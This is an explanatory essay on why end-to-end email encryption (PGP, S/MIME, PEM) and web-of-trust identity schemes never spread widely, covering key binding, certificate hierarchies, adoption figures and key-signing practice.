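# Why email encryption and web-of-trust identity schemes failed to deploy widely

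## What were PGP and S/MIME meant to do, and how few people used them?

PGP and S/MIME are systems for encrypting and signing email. Both provide end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo, and both let the recipient check who wrote a message. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. Its message and key formats later became an open standard, OpenPGP, whose best-known free implementation is GnuPG. S/MIME dates from the late 1990s and is built into many ordinary mail programs, including Outlook and Apple Mail. Some 35 years after PGP appeared, almost all email is still sent without either.

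PGP and S/MIME had far more trouble with establishing which key belonged to whom than with the mathematics. The same problem arises whenever someone wants to prove something to a stranger over an open network, such as who they are or that a program acts for them. Engineers now face it as they write standards for AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to take actions, often on a person's behalf.

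### How an email travels

When Alice writes to Bob, her mail program sends the message to her provider's server, usually over SMTP, the protocol for sending mail. That server looks up Bob's domain (the part of his address after the @) in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, to find the mail server responsible for it, and sends the message there, also over SMTP. Bob's program then fetches it from his provider. Forwarding rules and mailing lists can add more servers to the path.

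Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attempts to secure email, that security played no part in email's design. Whoever runs one of these servers can read the message. So can anyone who breaks into one, and because people keep their old mail, a break-in may expose many years of messages. Encryption between servers is usually opportunistic: the sending server starts in plain text and switches to an encrypted connection if the other server offers one. An attacker on the path can delete the command that makes the switch, and the servers then continue in plain text. Clark and colleagues cite measurements by Durumeric and colleagues, who found that in seven countries such tampering left 20% of the mail bound for Gmail unencrypted. MTA-STS addresses this by letting a domain announce that mail to it must be encrypted in transit, but few domains have adopted it,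 according to the blogger bfswa (2025) in *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt*.

Forging an email takes even less skill. An email has two sender addresses, one in the "envelope" that servers use for delivery and one in the From line that Bob reads, and the original SMTP specification included no check on either. Providers have since added checks on the sending domain. With DKIM, for instance, the sending server signs outgoing mail with a key that belongs to the domain. Bob's provider can then verify that a message came from example.com, but not that Alice wrote it, and the signature doesn't hide the text.

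PGP and S/MIME go further by moving the protection onto Alice's and Bob's own devices, so it no longer depends on who runs the servers or monitors the network.

### One message from Alice to Bob

Alice and Bob each have a key pair: a public key that anyone may know and a matching private key that only its owner holds. In RSA, the classic method, Bob's software picks two large secret prime numbers, multiplies them to get a number $n$, and works out two exponents $e$ and $d$ such that, for any whole number $k$ smaller than $n$,

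$$(k^e)^d \bmod n = k.$$

Bob publishes $n$ and $e$ and keeps $d$ secret. Anyone can encrypt $k$ by computing $c = k^e \bmod n$, and Bob recovers it by computing $c^d \bmod n$. Someone who could factor $n$ into its two primes could compute $d$, so the scheme's security depends on how hard it is to factor a large $n$.

RSA is slow and handles only short inputs, so both systems use it to encrypt a short key instead of the message itself. Alice's mail program generates a random key for each message, uses it to encrypt the text with a fast conventional cipher such as AES, encrypts that key with Bob's public key, and sends the encrypted text and key together. Bob's program decrypts the message key with his private key, then decrypts the text with the message key. The providers still learn that Alice wrote to Bob, and when, because SMTP can't deliver mail without addresses.

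Signing runs the same arithmetic the other way round. Alice's program computes a hash of her message, a short number $h$ that comes out different if anyone alters so much as a comma, and raises it to her own private exponent: $s = h^d \bmod n$, where $n$ and $d$ are now hers. Bob's program recomputes the hash from the text that arrived, computes $s^e \bmod n$ from Alice's public key, and compares the two. If they agree, whoever holds Alice's private key signed exactly this text. (Real implementations pad the numbers first, and newer keys often use elliptic curves in place of RSA, but the two keys play the same parts.)

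Alice can sign a message as soon as she has a key pair, but she can encrypt one to Bob only if he has already made a key pair too and she has his public key.

### Whose key is it?

Suppose Alice finds a public key online with the label bob@example.com. Nothing in the mathematics ties the number $n$ to Bob, and anybody can generate a key pair and label it with his address. If Mallory made this one and can intercept the mail, she can decrypt Alice's message, read it, encrypt it again with Bob's real key and send it on. Alice's signature is still valid because Mallory hasn't changed the signed text, and neither Alice nor Bob notices anything.

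Bob's public key is useless to Alice until she knows that it is Bob's. The link between a public key and the person, address or program it belongs to is called a key binding, and establishing that link is the key-binding problem. PGPKeys.EU's *The State of the Keyservers in 2024* (2024) opens with a remark by the computer scientist Dieter Gollmann that cryptography usually turns a problem of secure communication into a problem of managing keys.

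The usual way to check identity online is to email someone a link and see whether they click it. This doesn't work well for end-to-end email encryption. Joshua Cranmer observed in his blog post *Why email is hard, part 8* (2015) that the case for such encryption assumes other people may have access to your mailbox. Those people could also click the link.

There are four main ways around the problem. S/MIME uses one of them, certificate authorities (CAs), which are organisations that check who controls an address and then issue a certificate. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a name or a permission. Alice's mail program comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, so she doesn't have to make any judgement herself.

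PGP uses a web of trust, in which users sign one another's keys and each user decides whose signatures to trust. If Alice has checked Carol's key in person and trusts Carol's signatures, she can accept Bob's key once Carol has signed it.

Trust on first use requires no vouching. Alice's program accepts the first key it receives for Bob, stores it, and warns her if a later message comes with a different one. The warning only detects attackers who arrive after that first contact. It is also ambiguous, because Bob triggers it too if he loses his laptop and makes a new key. According to bfswa, many people use PGP this way in practice, despite the theory of the web of trust.

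A provider can also publish its users' keys. Proton, a Swiss email company, runs such a directory for its customers, and the Web Key Directory protocol lets the owner of any domain do the same, so that Alice's program can look up Bob's key automatically. But the provider that holds Bob's mail then also supplies his key, and a dishonest provider, or one under a court order, could supply a false one. For this reason, OpenPGP software and the messaging app Signal let two people compare fingerprints (short codes computed from their keys) another way, such as over the phone.

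### How many people used them

Mail records are the best evidence of use, because surveys depend on what people remember and how they understand the question. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky, Wiese and colleagues, 2022) examined a large university's mail from January 1994 to July 2021, covering 81,612,595 emails and 37,089 users. Such a study doesn't require breaking any encryption, because encrypted and signed messages carry a distinctive format label that anyone with access to the mail can see.

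Only 5.46% of the users, about 2,000 people, had ever used S/MIME or PGP. They and their correspondents signed 2.8% of the 81 million emails and encrypted 0.06%, or roughly 50,000. S/MIME had about six times as many users as PGP.

There were nearly 50 signed messages for each encrypted one. Part of the reason must be that a person can sign mail to anybody but encrypt only to the few who have keys. That can't be the whole reason, though, because Stransky and colleagues also looked at emails between S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates, and so had each other's keys. On average, these users encrypted only 3.36% of those emails.

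Stransky and colleagues attribute this to the trouble of managing keys, which persists after setup, and they found that people who used several mail programs signed and encrypted less. This fits how the systems work, since Bob can't read an encrypted message on his phone if his private key exists only on his office computer. A sender who has had one complaint about this will probably not encrypt the next message. But the figure alone doesn't show whether people find encryption inconvenient or see no need for it. Two colleagues arranging lunch, for example, have no reason to encrypt even if it takes only one click.

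These figures come from one university and may not hold elsewhere. Universities have IT departments that can help with certificates, which most private users lack, while a defence ministry whose staff carry smart cards would presumably encrypt far more. The 5.46% includes anyone who ever used either system, so it overstates regular use. The 0.06% is a share of all email, including newsletters and meeting reminders, and not of sensitive email, for which the share is unknown. The count also misses protection by other means. One of Cranmer's readers, an Estonian, described a speeding ticket that the police had sent him as an encrypted document attached to an unencrypted email. A single percentage for 27 years also hides any trend. Accounting for all these limits would probably still leave the share of encrypted email very small.

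### Guesses at the worldwide total

Nobody has a proper count of PGP and S/MIME users worldwide, because anyone can generate a PGP key without telling anyone, and many organisations issue S/MIME certificates internally. The available figures are a few estimates by people who know the field and some counts of things other than users.

In January 2015, Cranmer estimated that S/MIME had a few million users and PGP a few hundred thousand at best, against perhaps 4 billion active email addresses. He claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. For S/MIME, he assumed that every smart-card scheme supports it and noted two heavy users of such cards, the US Department of Defense and Estonia's national ID project. For PGP, he worked from the number of keys connected by signatures in the web of trust. An Estonian reader objected that Estonians use their ID cards to log in and sign documents,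 but practically never for email. Cranmer granted that this might be so, but maintained that S/MIME was still 10 to 20 times as popular as PGP, though very few people used either.

Six years later, Hallam-Baker (2021), a long-time designer of security protocols, put the number at roughly 1 to 2 million activated accounts "for both" in *What ever happened to end-to-end email encryption?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. It isn't clear whether he meant the two together or each, and he gave no method. Two million accounts would be about one for every two thousand of the more than 4 billion email users he mentioned.

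The largest recent count comes from *S/MINE* (Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2025), which searched 2,879 public directory servers, the online address books that organisations keep, and collected 41.7 million certificates. Of these, 38.4 million met the technical requirements for S/MIME. That is about ten times Cranmer's figure, but the number of certificates is a poor measure of the number of users. Some 16 million of them contained no email address, so a mail program would have nothing to match against the sender. Certificates also expire, most often after three years, so a person who stays in one job for twelve years can easily collect four.

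Some of the certificates probably had nothing to do with email. According to CA/Browser Forum's *2025-12-03 Minutes of the S/MIME Certificate Working Group* (2025), when the researchers presented their work to the group, one of them, Sebastian Schinzel, mentioned a provider whose signing certificates were indistinguishable from S/MIME ones. Stephen Davidson of the certificate company DigiCert cautioned that the pool, though large, might not be representative. It leaves out organisations that keep their directories private. Even if each of the 22.4 million certificates that contain an address belonged to a different, active user, they would represent a little over half a percent of the world's email users.

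The equivalent evidence for PGP comes from key servers, public databases to which people upload their keys. In May 2020 a post on a GNU mailing list announced that one network of these servers had passed 6 million keys. Another subscriber wondered whether these were regular keys, because uploads arrived at an even rate around the clock, which would be unusual for people. The servers accepted a key for any address without checking it, so 6 million is a poor guide to how many people used PGP.

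A stricter service, keys.openpgp.org, started in June 2019. It lists a key under an email address only after the owner has confirmed that address. Several PGP programs made it their default, and its operators reported more than 70,000 confirmed addresses in *Three months after launch* (2019) and 100,000 two months later in *celebrating 100k*. They called it a resounding success, which it was for a volunteer service. The total also gives some idea of the size of the active PGP community that year and is close to Cranmer's "few hundred thousand at best".

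Surveys give far higher numbers. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, reports in its 2025 paper on webmail requirements, *Anforderungen an sichere, transparente und benutzerfreundliche Webmail-Dienste*, that 16% of respondents said they used email encryption. The figure comes from the agency's regular consumer survey, the *Cybersicherheitsmonitor*, whose 2025 edition questioned 3,061 people in Germany through an online panel in February of that year. A July 2022 YouGov poll of more than 500 IT decision-makers at small and medium-sized German firms found 55% using encrypted email, according to B2B Cyber Security's *E-mail communication*. The poll was commissioned by mailbox.org, which sells secure email.

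It is hard to believe that 16% of Germans use PGP or S/MIME when only 5.46% of the people at a university had ever used either. More likely the respondents meant something else. R. Perlman, in the question Hallam-Baker was answering, suspected that people don't know what "encrypted email" means. It may be end-to-end encryption, a product in which a central server holds the keys, or just the protected connection between one mail server and the next. Anyone whose mail program shows a padlock might reasonably answer yes. The firms' 55% is also hard to interpret, because a company "uses" encrypted email if one department sends payroll data that way once a month. Even BSI, which quoted the 16%, calls end-to-end email encryption a niche topic, mostly for the technically skilled. *Secure Email* (2021), a usability study, found that 64% of its participants had never heard of S/MIME.

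Probably a few million people at most, out of more than 4 billion email users, use PGP or S/MIME, and the number who encrypt regularly must be smaller.

### What "failed" means

PGP and S/MIME failed as a way for ordinary people to protect ordinary mail, but they are still in use. Clark and colleagues note that firms with intellectual property to guard, and governments with regulations to satisfy, did adopt products based on S/MIME. BSI publishes certificates so that companies can encrypt the reports that German law requires them to send it (*S/MIME-Zertifikate zur Übermittlung von Meldungen*, 2025). The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and software makers agree on common rules, published its latest revision of the S/MIME requirements on 20 November 2026. People from Apple, Google, Mozilla and the US government's certificate programme attended its working group's meeting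 in December 2025.

OpenPGP has maintainers too. The old network of public key servers shrank from over 100 servers at its peak to 21, according to a January 2025 post on the GnuPG mailing list (2025), whose author insisted that the network was alive and well and ran on better software. PGPKeys.EU's *Keyserver Updates and Roadmap, December 2025* (2025) describes work to support a revised OpenPGP standard and, after that, keys meant to resist quantum computers. In May 2026, Shaw, Gallagher and Huigens (2026) proposed *OpenPGP HTTP Keyserver Protocol*, a draft internet standard for how programs query key servers.

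OpenPGP is most widely used today to verify software, not to encrypt email. Linux distributions such as Debian sign their software with OpenPGP keys, and every machine that runs Debian checks those signatures when it installs an update. Debian ships the public keys with the operating system, so users never have to find a key or decide whose it is.

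## Why did certificates from authorities stay inside organisations?

The first major attempt to secure email was Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM), a set of standards published in final form in February 1993 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. PEM encrypted and signed messages in much the same way as PGP and S/MIME. It relied on a single hierarchy of certificate authorities for the entire internet to establish who owned each key, and hardly anyone joined. S/MIME later kept the certificates but dropped the single hierarchy. It did find users, mostly in companies and ministries that managed certificates for their staff.

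### One root for the whole internet

Stephen Kent, an engineer at the American firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, chaired the group that wrote PEM. Kent (1993), in *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail*, a document better known as RFC 1422, laid out four levels:

- The root was the Internet Policy Registration Authority (IPRA), which the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, was to run. Every PEM program would contain its public key.
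- Policy authorities came next. Each published the rules that the authorities below it had to follow, such as how strictly to check identities. A bank could then choose a strict policy and a hobbyist a lax one.
- Ordinary certificate authorities belonged mostly to companies, universities and other organisations. A few would serve private individuals until governments took over the job.
- Users received their certificates from these ordinary authorities. Kent expected most people to get one through an employer or university, much like a staff ID card.

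A PEM certificate identified its owner by a "distinguished name" rather than an email address. The format came from X.500, a 1980s plan for a worldwide directory that national telephone companies would run. Kent's own name, which he gave as an example, began with his country, the US, then gave his state, city, employer and division, and finally "Steve Kent". A private individual's name could include a street address, so anyone who received the certificate could see where its owner lived. People who wanted to stay anonymous could get a "persona" certificate, for which the authority explicitly did not vouch for the name.

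An ordinary authority could certify only names that began with its own name, which limited the harm a careless or dishonest authority could do. Bolt Beranek and Newman's authority, for example, could issue certificates to the firm's staff but not to anyone at IBM.

Suppose Alice, who works at a company with its own authority, sends Bob a signed message, and the two have never written to each other. Her program attaches all the certificates he needs. Bob's program uses the root's public key to check the policy authority's certificate, which contains the policy authority's key. It uses that key to check the certificate of Alice's company, and the company's key to check Alice's certificate. Then it uses Alice's key to check the signature on the message. It also checks that no certificate has expired and that the names fit the rule. The program shows Bob Alice's distinguished name, and he has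 to recognise her from that name because PEM didn't authenticate the address in the From line.

His program must also check whether an issuer has withdrawn any of the certificates, perhaps because a thief copied a key or an employee left. Each authority publishes a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers it has withdrawn. Kent required each list to include the date of the next one, so that a program could tell when its copy was out of date. If an authority publishes every 30 days, a stolen key can look valid for almost a month. The authority could publish an extra list in an emergency, but PEM had no way of alerting anyone to it.

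The lists can also grow long, because a revoked certificate stays on the list until its original expiry date. If an authority has $N$ certificates in use, each valid for $L$ years, and revokes a fraction $r$ of them each year, the list holds roughly $NrL/2$ entries, since a revoked certificate has on average half its life left. A firm with 10,000 staff, three-year certificates and 10% of its people leaving each year would have a list of about 1,500 entries, and everyone who corresponds with the firm needs a current copy.

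### What had to exist before the first message

Before two companies could exchange signed mail under these rules, the Internet Society had to set up the root. Someone also had to establish a policy authority, which meant publishing a policy, signing a legal agreement with the root, paying it a fee and obtaining any patent licences. Each company then had to choose a distinguished name, get its own authority certified, issue certificates to its staff and publish a revocation list, even if it was empty.

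Nobody ever set up the single root, according to *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026), a history of who came to control internet certificates. It isn't obvious how much this mattered. In February 1994 Robert Jueneman of the telephone company GTE replied on PEM's mailing list to a colleague whose list of obstacles included an "appalling inability" to get the top of the hierarchy running. In *Impediments to PEM deployment* (1994), Jueneman didn't consider the missing root a significant barrier, because the available programs wouldn't have supported its key anyway. Both men agreed that joining the hierarchy was hard, which Jueneman blamed on the rule about names and the need for corporate approval to set up an authority.

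Carl Ellison, an engineer at the computer maker Stratus, explained in *re. non-use of PEM* (1994) that he wanted encryption for joint engineering work and for letters to a patent attorney, but couldn't find anyone at Stratus whose job it would be to run a certificate authority. Somebody would also have had to choose the company's official distinguished name, and he guessed that getting permission to act on the company's behalf might take a year or two. So he used RIPEM, a program that followed PEM's message format but didn't need its hierarchy of certificate authorities, and collected his colleagues' public keys in person. He believed that PEM would have spread much sooner if it had started this way and added a directory later.

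Ellison's message also contains some evidence of weak demand. He had described PEM to various executives, and only a few were even marginally interested. A simpler PEM would have suited his own group, which already had a use for encryption, but perhaps not the rest of Stratus.

A member of PASSWORD, a European pilot project that built several PEM programs, similarly wrote in *Re: CA Names* (1994) that people must be able to adopt a new technology one computer at a time. He contrasted this with the security features of X.400, a rival email system, which were useless until an organisation had upgraded all its mail servers.

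### Names, control and money

PEM's developers were arguing about the names used in its certificates within weeks of publication. At a meeting in March 1993, Trusted Information Systems, which had written the main PEM program, proposed putting ordinary email addresses in certificates and loosening the hierarchy. *Minutes of the Privacy Enhanced Mail Working Group (PEM)* (Kent, 1993) records the objection that a much looser system might work no better than PGP.

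In the minutes for July 1993, Kent argued that distinguished names describe a person better than addresses do and let one certificate serve somebody with several mailboxes. Mail servers of the time also sometimes rewrote addresses in transit, so the address the recipient saw might not match the one in the certificate. He added that a good program would ask the user to type a distinguished name at most once. These were reasonable points, but in his own comparison he described the infrastructure for distinguished names as "sparse" and that for domain names as "extensive". Everyone with email already had an address, but almost nobody had a distinguished name or any other reason to get one.

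Jueneman's colleague thought the tie to X.500 was a big mistake. He explained that the designers had hoped to use a certificate system that someone else would already have paid for. But another message from the same month, *Re: FYI* (1994), acknowledged that hardly any X.500 service existed by then.

According to Clark and colleagues, privacy advocates also objected to PEM's centralised hierarchy and preferred PGP because it had none. Kent would have replied that PEM let users choose among policies, including ones that allowed anonymous certificates. But one organisation still had to approve every policy authority, which was unlikely to appeal to people who wanted encryption to protect them from governments and large companies.

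Cost mattered too, though the price of a certificate was a small part of it. Mueller recounts that under an earlier version of the plan, from 1989, each organisation would have paid RSA Data Security, which controlled the RSA patent, $25 every two years. By July 1993 RSA was running a free trial service for persona certificates. The larger expense was the time needed to set up and run the authorities, which Jueneman thought too high to justify for private email alone. Licensing was another obstacle. Jueneman complained that companies had no PEM program for Windows or the Mac that they could use without breaking licence terms, and he offered to pay for even a poor one.

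The evidence on legal liability is weaker and does not establish that fear of lawsuits stopped anyone from running the root. Kent's rules required a contract between the root and each policy authority. Jueneman's colleague listed lawyers among several "psychological barriers", along with export controls and a perfectionist wish to get the infrastructure right the first time.

### Attachments

PEM was also slow to support MIME, the standard that lets email carry attachments, multiple parts and characters outside plain English text. A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but mail servers of the time could change a MIME message's encoding or line endings without changing what the reader saw. The hash would then differ, and Bob's program would wrongly report a forgery.

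In March 1993, a month after the IETF published PEM, the chair of the MIME group proposed replacing PEM's message format with one that required MIME. Opponents expected the change to cause a delay of six months or more and to shut out people whose mail programs couldn't handle MIME. Others at the meeting said they would not bother to build a version of PEM without MIME. Anyone planning a product had a good reason to wait. In July the group made no real progress because the latest draft left out changes the group had already discussed.

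A year later the problem was still unsolved. The July 1994 minutes describe a new proposal to convert everything to a fixed, plain encoding before signing it. The group agreed that this was painful, but nobody had found another method that fitted MIME. Several people worried that the growing number of options would stop programs from working together. Clark and colleagues cite this slow progress as one cause of PEM's failure, after which industry backed S/MIME.

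### S/MIME lets anyone be the root

RSA Data Security developed S/MIME during the 1990s, and the IETF adopted it as a standard in 1999. It supported MIME messages from the start. It has no single root, so a mail program accepts certificates from any authority on its list. An organisation can create its own root and add it to its staff's computers, which Clark and colleagues describe as the most common arrangement.

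The names in certificates changed as well. Certificates still have a distinguished name field, but from version 3 of S/MIME the email address was supposed to go in a separate field for alternative names. *EmailAddress history question* (2001), a message on the S/MIME mailing list, quotes the rule and asks why it changed. Bob's program can now compare the address in the certificate with the one in the From line, so he doesn't have to interpret a string of countries and departments.

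These changes removed the problem that had stopped Ellison. A company can set up a certificate authority and encrypt its internal mail without waiting for anyone outside.

Mail between companies is harder. Suppose Alice's employer runs its own authority and Bob works somewhere else. His mail program doesn't have her employer's root on its list, so it warns him that it can't verify her signature. Bob's IT department could add that root, but without limits, his program would accept that authority's certificates for any address, including those of Bob's colleagues. PEM's rule about names would have prevented this.

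Alice's employer could instead buy certificates from a commercial authority that mail programs already accept. But any of these authorities can vouch for any address, so Bob depends on the least careful of them. Clark and colleagues cite a case study by Kapadia, who found that software makers install too many trusted authorities and that users have little way to judge them.

Commercial authorities also limited their legal risk. Mueller explains that they didn't need new laws, because click-through agreements let them set terms for both the people who bought certificates and the people who relied on them. VeriSign, which RSA Data Security spun off in 1995, gave certain warranties in its *Certification Practice Statement*, disclaimed the rest and capped its liability. Customers had to report stolen private keys themselves.

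### What Alice has to do by herself

Now suppose Alice is a freelance translator with no IT department, and wants to exchange encrypted mail with Bob, one of her clients.

Alice first chooses an authority that Bob's program accepts. The CA/Browser Forum's rules for S/MIME certificates, first published in January 2023, define four types. For the simplest, the authority checks only that she controls the mailbox. The other three add the verified name of a person, an organisation or both. The mailbox check can be automatic, so a basic certificate should be cheap to issue. Jueneman suggested something very similar for PEM in 1994. But as Cranmer pointed out, anyone who can read Alice's mail can pass the check.

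She then needs a key pair. If her own computer generates it, she has to move the private key to her other devices. The authority could generate it for her, but it would then have a copy of her private key, at least briefly.

Next Alice installs the certificate and private key. Clark and colleagues cite Orman's finding that the process depends on whether the operating system, the mail program or a separate certificate manager receives the file. She must repeat the process on her phone, and if she reads her mail in a browser, there may be nowhere to install the key.

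Sharing the certificate is the easiest part. When Alice sends Bob a signed message, it includes her certificate, which his email program can save and use to encrypt his replies. But Alice can't encrypt anything to Bob until he has gone through the same steps and sent her a signed message.

The certificate expires after one or a few years. She gets a new one, usually with a new key pair, installs it on every device and sends signed messages to her contacts so that their programs pick it up. Anyone who misses the change may keep encrypting to the old key.

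She can't delete the old private keys either. Encrypted messages normally stay encrypted in her mailbox, and each can be opened only with the key that was current when it arrived. After ten years she might need four or five keys on each new laptop to read all her mail. Kent had foreseen this problem with PEM and suggested storing messages decrypted where secrecy allowed. Clark and colleagues report similar advice from NIST, the US standards agency, which recommends decrypting mail on arrival and re-encrypting it with a separate storage key, though few freelancers are likely to do that.

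### When someone else holds the keys

A company or ministry can take over nearly all of this work. When the IT department creates an account for a new employee, its software can generate the keys, issue the certificate, install both and list the certificate in the staff directory. IBM Notes, an email and office system for companies, worked this way. Everyone's computer already has the organisation's root certificate, so colleagues can send one another encrypted email from the first day.

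The organisation usually keeps a copy of the private keys too. Employees who lose a laptop can still read their old mail, and the company can scan messages for malware, meet legal requirements to keep records and investigate fraud. Most employees would probably accept this for work email, but it means the encryption protects them from outsiders and not from their employer.

In early 2017, Google brought a version of this called hosted S/MIME to webmail. An organisation or user uploads certificates from a publicly trusted authority with the matching private keys. Google's servers then automatically encrypt and sign mail to other participants, and decrypt what arrives. Users don't have to move keys between devices or keep old ones, and Google can still filter spam. But Google can also read the messages, so this isn't end-to-end encryption. Clark and colleagues rate it as more reliable than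 the opportunistic encryption between mail servers. Somebody still has to obtain the certificates, so hosted S/MIME is much more convenient for a company than for an individual.

### Why so few people bought certificates

By the early 2000s, many firms that had expected to sell certificates to the general public had given up. A 1999 market forecast had put the industry's revenue at $1.4 billion by 2003. Lopez, Oppliger and Pernul (2005) wrote in *Why have public key infrastructures failed so far?* that only a few companies were making a profit. Their paper covers certificates of all kinds and offers experienced opinion rather than measurement, but S/MIME is a good test of its explanations.

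Some of these explanations apply equally to certificates that succeeded. Lopez and colleagues complained that X.509, the standard format for certificates, has so many optional fields that products often fail to work together. They added that revocation lists are awkward, that asking a server about each certificate instead is burdensome, and that many programs ignore revocation altogether. These criticisms were correct, but website certificates use the same format, have had the same trouble with revocation, and spread anyway. Poor revocation makes S/MIME less safe, but it probably didn't put off many users, since most would never have noticed it.

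Their argument about names is also weaker for email, because every email address is built on the domain name system, which they named as one of the few worldwide systems of unique names that work. They held that such systems are very hard to maintain, and that the field for alternative names in newer certificates hadn't solved the problem. S/MIME could use email addresses from 1999 onwards, but most people still didn't adopt it. Organisations do seem to have kept some of their X.500 habits, since Öndarö and colleagues found 16 million certificates without an email address.

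Lopez and colleagues explain the pattern better when they discuss relations between authorities. Two authorities can certify each other, so that the users of one accept certificates from the other, but Lopez and colleagues knew of no significant case where this had worked. Each authority maintained that its own checks were better than its competitors' and saw no reason to help them. Two companies with internal authorities have even less incentive, because their IT departments would take on work and risk for a few messages. This explanation fits S/MIME well, since it works inside organisations and becomes difficult between them.

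The legal problems were mostly about signatures. German law made an authority liable for failures by its equipment or staff, and national rules covered details down to the thickness of its walls. A customer could be held to anything signed with her key, even if she had never seen it. These points matter little for a basic email certificate under terms like VeriSign's, but they help to explain why few people wanted certificates for signing contracts, especially as simpler methods were available. Brooke and Paige (2018), in *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography*, describe a health regulator in England that accepted a typed name or an email address as an electronic signature.

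Lopez and colleagues considered financial obstacles the most important. They argued that few people would buy certificates because few applications used them, and that developers had little reason to build such applications while few people had certificates. They described a group of Swiss companies that tried to work out a business case after the country's main provider closed in 2001, and mostly learned how hard it was to make a living from certificates.

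Price alone can't explain why certificates stayed inside organisations. RSA offered free certificates in 1993, but PEM still wasn't widely adopted. In Stransky and colleagues' study, even S/MIME users who already had each other's certificates rarely encrypted. Alice's main burden is the time she spends installing, renewing and keeping keys, and the benefit depends on how many of her correspondents do the same.

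Lopez and colleagues expected certificates to spread once operating systems issued them with each new account, without the user noticing. Many employees already get theirs in roughly this way. For personal email, the provider would have to issue the certificates. It would then either hold the private keys, as Google does with hosted S/MIME, or need software that keeps the keys on the user's devices and copies them safely between those devices.

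## Why did the web of trust not grow beyond small groups?

Alice, the freelance translator, could have started using PGP without buying a certificate. She would have made a key pair, signed the keys of people she knew and asked them to sign hers. Zimmermann described the plan in the 1992 manual for PGP 2.0. Each user would choose "trusted introducers", people whose signatures she was willing to rely on, and would hand out her own key with the signatures she had collected. He expected these separate choices to produce a "decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence", with no organisation in charge.

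A web did emerge, but its well-connected part peaked at about 62,000 keys, and most PGP users were never in it.

### Knowing Carol's key and trusting Carol's judgement

PGP separates confidence that a key belongs to the person named on it, which GnuPG calls "validity", from confidence in that person as an introducer, which GnuPG calls "ownertrust". Alice can be certain that a key belongs to her brother and also know that he would sign anything a stranger put in front of him. Validity comes from signatures, which are usually public. Alice sets ownertrust herself, one person at a time, and it stays on her computer.

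To sign Carol's key, Alice's program hashes Carol's public key together with the name and address on it, and signs the hash with Alice's private key. Any key that Alice has signed herself is valid for her. GnuPG's *How to change the configuration*, a chapter of the program's manual, gives the default rule for all other keys. Let $F$ be the number of fully trusted people who have signed a key and $M$ the number of marginally trusted ones, counting only signers whose own keys are already valid for Alice. GnuPG accepts the key if

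$$F \ge 1 \quad \text{or} \quad M \ge 3,$$

provided that the chain of signatures leading to it from Alice's own key has no more than five steps.

Suppose Alice has met Carol, Dave and Erin and signed their keys. She trusts Carol fully as an introducer, and Dave and Erin marginally. She has never met Bob, Grace or Heidi.

| Key | Who signed it | Alice's trust in the signers | Does GnuPG accept it? |
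|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | Carol | full | yes |
| Grace's | Dave and Erin | marginal, marginal | no, it needs one more |
| Heidi's | Bob | none set | no |

Alice's program does not accept Heidi's key, even though it has just accepted Bob's. Carol's signature certifies that Bob's key belongs to him, but not that he checks other people's identities carefully. To accept Heidi's key, Alice would have to judge how carefully Bob does this, and she knows him only through Carol. For a chain of the full five steps, she would have to rate four introducers, three of whom she has probably never met.

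The rule of three also assumes that the three signers checked the key separately. If each marginal introducer wrongly signs a false key one time in ten, three separate checks will all fail only one time in a thousand. But if all three looked at the same forged passport, the chance that they all sign the false key is closer to one in ten.

### What it takes to sign a key

A careful signer meets the key's owner to compare fingerprints, checks a passport or similar document, and exchanges email with the address on the key. GnuPG lets signers record how thorough they were, from level 0 (no particular claim, the default) to level 3 (extensive checks), but doesn't define "extensive". It ignores level 1 signatures, whose signers say they didn't check the key at all, but counts level 0 signatures, whose signers may not have checked it either.

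Since signing a key usually requires meeting its owner, PGP users hold key-signing parties, often at software conferences. Wolf and González Quiroga (2018), in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, measured those held at the annual conference of Debian, the Linux distribution. The largest, in Heidelberg in 2015, had 282 participants. For everyone to check everyone else, each would have had to inspect 281 documents and fingerprints, which takes more than two hours at 30 seconds apiece. In practice they signed far fewer keys. The average participant's key linked directly to 3.5% of the others' keys before the party and 6.5% fifteen weeks afterwards.

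Large key-signing parties also made people careless. At the 2006 conference in Mexico, a well-known developer presented an official-looking identity document from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a state. Wolf and González Quiroga took this as proof that, among more than 150 people, each participant only glanced at the documents because everybody else was checking them too. Debian then replaced the procedure in which everyone queued to check everyone with encouragement to have longer conversations, which produce fewer but better signatures.

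Linux kernel developers had similar doubts. One of them, Jon Masters, had stopped going to key-signing parties because "they were mostly a show", according to a reply to him in the mailing-list thread *kernel.org status* (2011). The reply also describes a subtler failure, in which people check fingerprints at the party, then download the keys later and sign them without comparing the fingerprints again. An attacker who had replaced a key in the meantime would get genuine signatures on the replacement.

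After all this, Alice still has to rate how much she trusts each introducer. The GnuPG developers say the whole process is time-consuming and that even security-conscious users rarely do it thoroughly. They admit their evidence is anecdotal, but they have been hearing from PGP users for a long time.

### How far the web reached

Alice can use the web of trust to check a stranger's key only if a chain of signatures leads from her key to the stranger's. The largest group of keys in which every key has a chain to every other is called the "strong set". In January 1996 it had 2,047 keys, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, and only about a third of all keys carried a signature from another key.

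*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) analysed a December 2009 copy of the public key servers' database, which contained 2,725,504 keys. Only 325,410 of these were in working order and had signed another key or received a signature, and 44,952, or 1.6% of all the keys, were in the strong set.

Even inside the strong set, the average chain between two keys was about six steps long, one more than GnuPG accepts. The best-placed key could reach about 40,100 others within five steps, while three quarters of the keys could reach at most 30,500, or roughly two thirds of the set. Ulrich and colleagues considered this a good result, but their figures are upper limits because they assume that each user trusts every signer along the way, which nobody does. Most keys in the set also had only one or two signatures, too few for the rule of three marginal introducers,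 so anyone checking such a key needed a single chain of people they trusted fully.

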